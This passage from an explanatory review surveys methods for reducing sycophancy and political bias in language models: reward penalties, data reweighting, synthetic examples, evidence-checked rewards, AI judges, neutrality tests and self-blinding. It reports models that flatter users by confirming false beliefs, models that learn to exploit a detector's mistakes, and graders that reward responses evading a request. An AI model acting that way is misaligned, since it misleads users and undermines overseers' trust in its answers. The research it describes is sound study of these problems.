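In the example, the average weights are about 2.72 for confirmations and 1 for corrections, so the penalty is ln(2.72) / 2, or 0.5. This cancels the raters' preference and returns the share of confirmations from 54 to 30 per cent. If corrections have the higher average weight, the share of confirmations falls without a penalty, so the penalty is zero.

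The right penalty depends on the pressure, β, as well as the ratings. In the earlier case where one correction in ten was unusually good, the formula gives a penalty of 0.40 when β is 0.5. When β is 2, it gives no penalty because the unusually good correction wins without one.

The penalty keeps the rate at which the model confirms the error from rising above its starting level of 30 per cent, but does not lower it. A penalty of 1 would cut the rate to 14 per cent, but would also move the model further from the one that the ratings alone would produce.

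Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computing, and the results might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty that keeps average agreement unchanged, though agreement can still change a lot on individual prompts. Suppose a model confirms each of two false beliefs 30 per cent of the time, and the reward favours confirmation by 1 for the first belief and by 0 for the second. With a β of 2, a shared penalty of about 0.6 keeps the average at 30 per cent, but agreement with the first belief rises to 49 per cent and agreement with the second falls to 11 per cent.

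### Detecting agreement with a false belief

To apply the penalty, a developer has to know whether the user's belief is false and whether the response agrees with it. If the developer didn't check whether the belief was false, training would also discourage the model from agreeing with a Republican who correctly says that unemployment fell under Reagan.

The second judgement is hard when a reply agrees indirectly, for example by listing only gloomy statistics from the Obama years. Shapira and colleagues suggest using another language model or a small trained classifier as the detector, but warn that the model being trained can learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. If the detector catches only explicit statements, the model could learn to imply that unemployment rose.

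Papadatos and Freedman ran an early test of a similar penalty in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024). They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a reward model's internal activity, to detect sycophantic answers, and subtracted its score from the reward. A language model then commented on 300 poems three times each: once with no hint of the user's opinion, once after the user claimed to like the poem, and once after the user claimed to dislike it. The researchers measured how much more often a claim to like the poem produced warmer comments than a claim to dislike it did.

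As the number of candidates grew to 32, the user's opinion had more influence on the comment that scored best under the original reward and less on the one that scored best under the adjusted reward.

Shapira and colleagues cite this as support for a single shared penalty, but the test was easier than the unemployment question. Whether a poem is good is partly a matter of taste, so there was no false belief to identify. The result shows that a penalty can make comments depend less on the user's opinion, but not that it makes a model correct errors. Papadatos and Freedman also selected among finished responses instead of retraining the language model, so it could not learn to evade the probe. They left the penalty's effect on the general quality of answers to later research. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their minimal penalty.

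### Reweighting by whether the user is right

Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a model could learn to favour agreement in general, even if raters mostly reward agreement with users who are right.

Suppose users are right in 80 of 100 comparisons and wrong in the other 20. The agreeing response wins 70 per cent of the first group and 45 per cent of the second, or 65 per cent overall. A reward model that cannot distinguish the two groups would score agreement about 0.62 higher in every comparison, including those where the user is wrong and raters more often preferred a correction.

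Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend sorting the data by whether users' claims are true and adjusting the weight of each group before training. In the example, weighting the two groups equally would cut the reward for agreement to about 0.30. Giving the mistaken users four-fifths of the weight would cut it to zero, but the reward model would then no longer favour agreeing with users who are right. Reweighting works best if the extra weight on false claims helps the reward model learn to recognise them.

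Reweighting could also backfire. Among American annotators in Community Alignment, the preference for agreement was stronger for invalid factual claims than for valid ones. Giving the invalid claims more weight would teach a model to agree with falsehoods, so a developer would need new ratings for them. The validity labels also need checking, because the team's full grading process disagreed with experts on 7.1 per cent of 99 held-out cases. The team proposed reweighting as a remedy but did not report training a model on reweighted data.

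### Examples that make the user's opinion irrelevant

A developer can also add training examples in which following the user's opinion doesn't help the model answer correctly. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) built such examples from 17 public datasets in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*. Each example included a claim, such as that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment, and an invented user who agreed or disagreed at random, which didn't change the correct answer.

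The researchers first removed claims that the model got wrong when no user gave an opinion. If a model cannot reliably tell whether a claim is true, the correct answers in its training examples agree or disagree with the user in no pattern it can learn, so it may learn to guess. A 62-billion-parameter model was almost always right after training on the filtered claims, but behaved erratically when the researchers skipped the filtering.

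The method was tested on false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. All but the smallest of Google's Flan-PaLM models rejected these almost every time when the user gave no opinion, but tended to accept them when the user said they were correct. After the extra training, the larger models rejected them whatever the user said. The smallest model got worse and always accepted them, perhaps because it had passed the filter by guessing.

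Averaged across three sets of opinion questions, the models repeated the user's view 4.7 to 10 per cent less often. Papadatos and Freedman report that the improvement was about 20 per cent on a survey of language researchers and did not extend to the political or philosophical questions. These results are consistent, since a fall of 20 per cent on one set and none on the other two averages about 7 per cent. The training examples introduced the user as a linguistics professor and asked about linguistics, so they probably resembled the researchers' survey more than the political questions.

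For the Republican's question, a developer could pair the unemployment figures with invented users, some who believe the rate rose and others who believe it fell. But the filter would remove the example if the model had not already learned the figures, so the method can help a model stick to facts it has learned but cannot teach it new ones.

### Rewards checked against evidence

For facts the model lacks, a developer can reward answers that match a reliable record. In the unemployment example, a program could compare the figures in each response with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' data and add a bonus of 1 if they match. Raters would still prefer the confirmation by 0.5, but the bonus would put corrections ahead by 0.5. With a β of 2, the share of confirmations would fall from 30 to 14 per cent.

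The program does not require information about the user's beliefs or whether the response agrees with them, and it also discourages errors that please nobody. But it does require figures for the right dates.

Rewarding accuracy on some subjects may not make a model more resistant to pressure on others. Blank and colleagues found that after OLMo 3 was trained on tasks with checkable answers, it gave way to users' objections about as often as before. A developer who wants a model to keep its accurate answers about unemployment when users object may therefore have to include political facts, and users who dispute them, in the tasks with checkable answers.

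Rewards from a program that checks whether answers are correct do not suit contested questions, such as whether abortion should be legal, because marking one view correct would enforce the developer's opinion. Checking individual statements also fails to catch a one-sided selection of facts, because a list of only gloomy statistics would pass if each one were true.

### Why training for truth can produce a political lean

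Looking up every claim is impractical, so a developer might train a reward model to recognise true statements in general. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) found that such models can favour one political side. They trained reward models of three sizes on each of four datasets, covering school science, facts from Wikipedia, questions that people often get wrong, and simple facts written by AI. The models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic.

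The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, and the gap was usually wider for larger models. It was widest on topics such as climate, energy and labour unions. The right-leaning statements tended to score higher on taxes and the death penalty.

Political material in the datasets is an unlikely cause of the left lean. Before training, the researchers removed the political material they found, which made up about 2 per cent of one dataset and less than 1 per cent of the others. They also considered whether true statements and left-leaning ones share a style, such as using fewer negative words. A simple model that learned only from short word sequences would pick up such a pattern, but its results matched the lean only for the AI-written facts, not for the other three datasets.

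The models may instead have learned associations from their pretraining text, where scientific language and left-leaning views on climate may often appear together. Some political statements also rest on factual claims, and a model that has learned science should score a denial of climate change lower. GPT-3.5, which wrote the political statements, may also have made the left-leaning ones sound more factual. The study did not determine which of these explanations matters most. The newer chatbots in Törnberg and Schimmel's audit also leaned left, but they went through many kinds of training, so the audit cannot show whether training for truth contributed.

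This lean is political bias, not sycophancy, but it is a reason to check factual claims against records where possible and not to use a general truth score to choose between opinions.

### Written principles and AI judges

Another alternative to human ratings is to have an AI judge apply written principles to each response. Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as supporting such methods, since explicit rules need not reflect raters' preference for agreement.

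Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes how the company rewards Claude for responses that fit written character traits. One trait is to answer without being identifiable as conservative or liberal. The company separately instructs Claude to be factually accurate and to represent several perspectives where there is no factual or moral consensus.

The wording of a principle can lead a judge to reward agreement again, as when the judge in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment treated "social harmony" as a reason to leave errors uncorrected. One of Anthropic's own traits could be read in a similar way, because it describes Claude as having no business "to push humans to challenge their perspectives" but also as presenting objective data. A judge that stressed not pushing people might mark down a response telling the Republican that unemployment fell, while one that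 stressed objective data would reward it.

A rubric for factual questions could avoid this by accepting only responses with the right figures and then choosing the kindest of them. The judge could still make mistakes. *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that when Anthropic compared its usual grader with GPT-5, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed even though one of them sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked. Training on such ratings would reward a model for evading requests.

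### What developers' neutrality tests miss

Developers also use AI judges to test finished models. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, giving personal political opinions, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. Scores ranged from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more bias.

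The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors. The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions and worse on charged questions, especially liberal ones. Audits that stated the user's identity found larger shifts for conservatives. These results are compatible because OpenAI measured how biased each answer was, not how far it had shifted. A model that starts on the left can shift a long way for a conservative and still finish near the centre.

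Anthropic's test uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as one request to argue for the Democrats' healthcare policy and one to argue for the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two responses in each pair were equally thorough and well supported. In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent, Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66. Some models had their usual system instructions and others had none, which may have affected the ranking.

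Scores have since risen. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives Mythos 5.1 98.3 per cent without system instructions, compared with 94.9 for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1 to 2.1 per cent. In October 2026, Anthropic reported 99 per cent for three newer models, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an editorial on an automated news site. The site also ran a smaller test on two of them, in which a judge from outside Anthropic found them even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 prompt pairs.

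A chatbot can treat two requests equally and still answer both falsely. Suppose it tells a Republican that unemployment rose under Obama and a Democrat that it rose under Reagan, with equally detailed arguments. Both claims are false, but the chatbot has treated the users as equally as if it had corrected them both. If one user asked for evidence that unemployment rose under Obama and another asked for evidence that it fell, the chatbot would be wrong to support both claims equally strongly, because only one is true.

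Timoneda notes that both companies' tests change the slant of the prompt, not the user, and examine only one reply. In OpenAI's test, changing the slant often changes the question too. The mildly liberal question about the border is why conservatives oppose immigration there, while the mildly conservative one is about the costs of an open border, so good answers would contain different facts. Neither test therefore shows whether different users who ask the same question get the same facts.

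*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) describes a Princeton University test in which 160 Americans asked the same election questions in their own ChatGPT accounts just before the 2026 midterm elections. They asked twice with the chatbot's memory of them switched on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated the answers for partisan slant without being told which ones were given with memory on.

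With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. The difference in slant between answers with and without memory was also about 0.1 points larger, on a seven-point scale, than the difference between two answers without memory. Both effects are small, and the results are preliminary. ChatGPT recommended a vote in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about voting, and the researchers think the slant came from what the answers emphasised. They rated slant but did not check whether the facts changed, which their design could also be used to do.

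### Hiding the user from the model

Switching memory off hides some information about the user from the model, but the current message may still reveal the user's side. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tests a more thorough method, in which a fresh copy of the model answers without knowing which side the user is on.

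The researchers used 60 personal disputes, such as one between roommates about cleaning. Every prompt contained both people's accounts, and they varied only which account belonged to the user and which came first. For GPT-4.1, presenting an account as the user's own raised the log-odds of the model siding with it by 9.3 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 11,000. For Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, the increase was 16.1.

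Instructions did not solve the models' bias towards the user. Qwen remained strongly biased whatever the researchers told it. GPT-4.1 became less biased when told to ignore which side was the user's, but began to favour the other person when told not to be sycophantic.

The researchers then gave each model the verdict of a copy of itself that had seen the two accounts labelled with random letters. GPT-4.1 followed the copy's verdict 79 per cent of the time overall, 83 per cent when it favoured the user and 76 per cent when it did not. Some sycophancy therefore remained, though much less than with instructions alone. The researchers had to write the blinded prompts themselves, because the models rarely consulted a copy on their own and often left out information it needed.

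A chatbot could use this method for the Republican's question by sending a copy of itself the question "What happened to unemployment under Obama?" with no profile or earlier conversation. It could then give the user the copy's figures in a suitable tone. The extra step would take time and computing power, and the main model might still not use the copy's answer. The method does not change the reward, but a developer could also reward the main model for keeping to the copy's facts. Christian and Mazor did not test political questions, and a wrong answer from the copy would mislead both Republicans and Democrats.

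The table compares what each method needs and which problems it leaves.

| Method | What it needs | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement penalty | A detector of agreement and a label for false beliefs | Agreement already present before preference training |
| Reweighting by validity | Labels showing which users are right | Raters' preference for particular falsehoods |
| Examples with irrelevant opinions | Claims the model already judges correctly | Facts the model does not know |
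| Rewards checked against evidence | A reliable record | Slanted selection of true facts, and disputes about values |
| Written principles and an AI judge | A rubric that puts accuracy before comfort | The judge's own biases |
| Hiding the user | Removal of every clue to the user's views | Errors and political leanings that affect all users |
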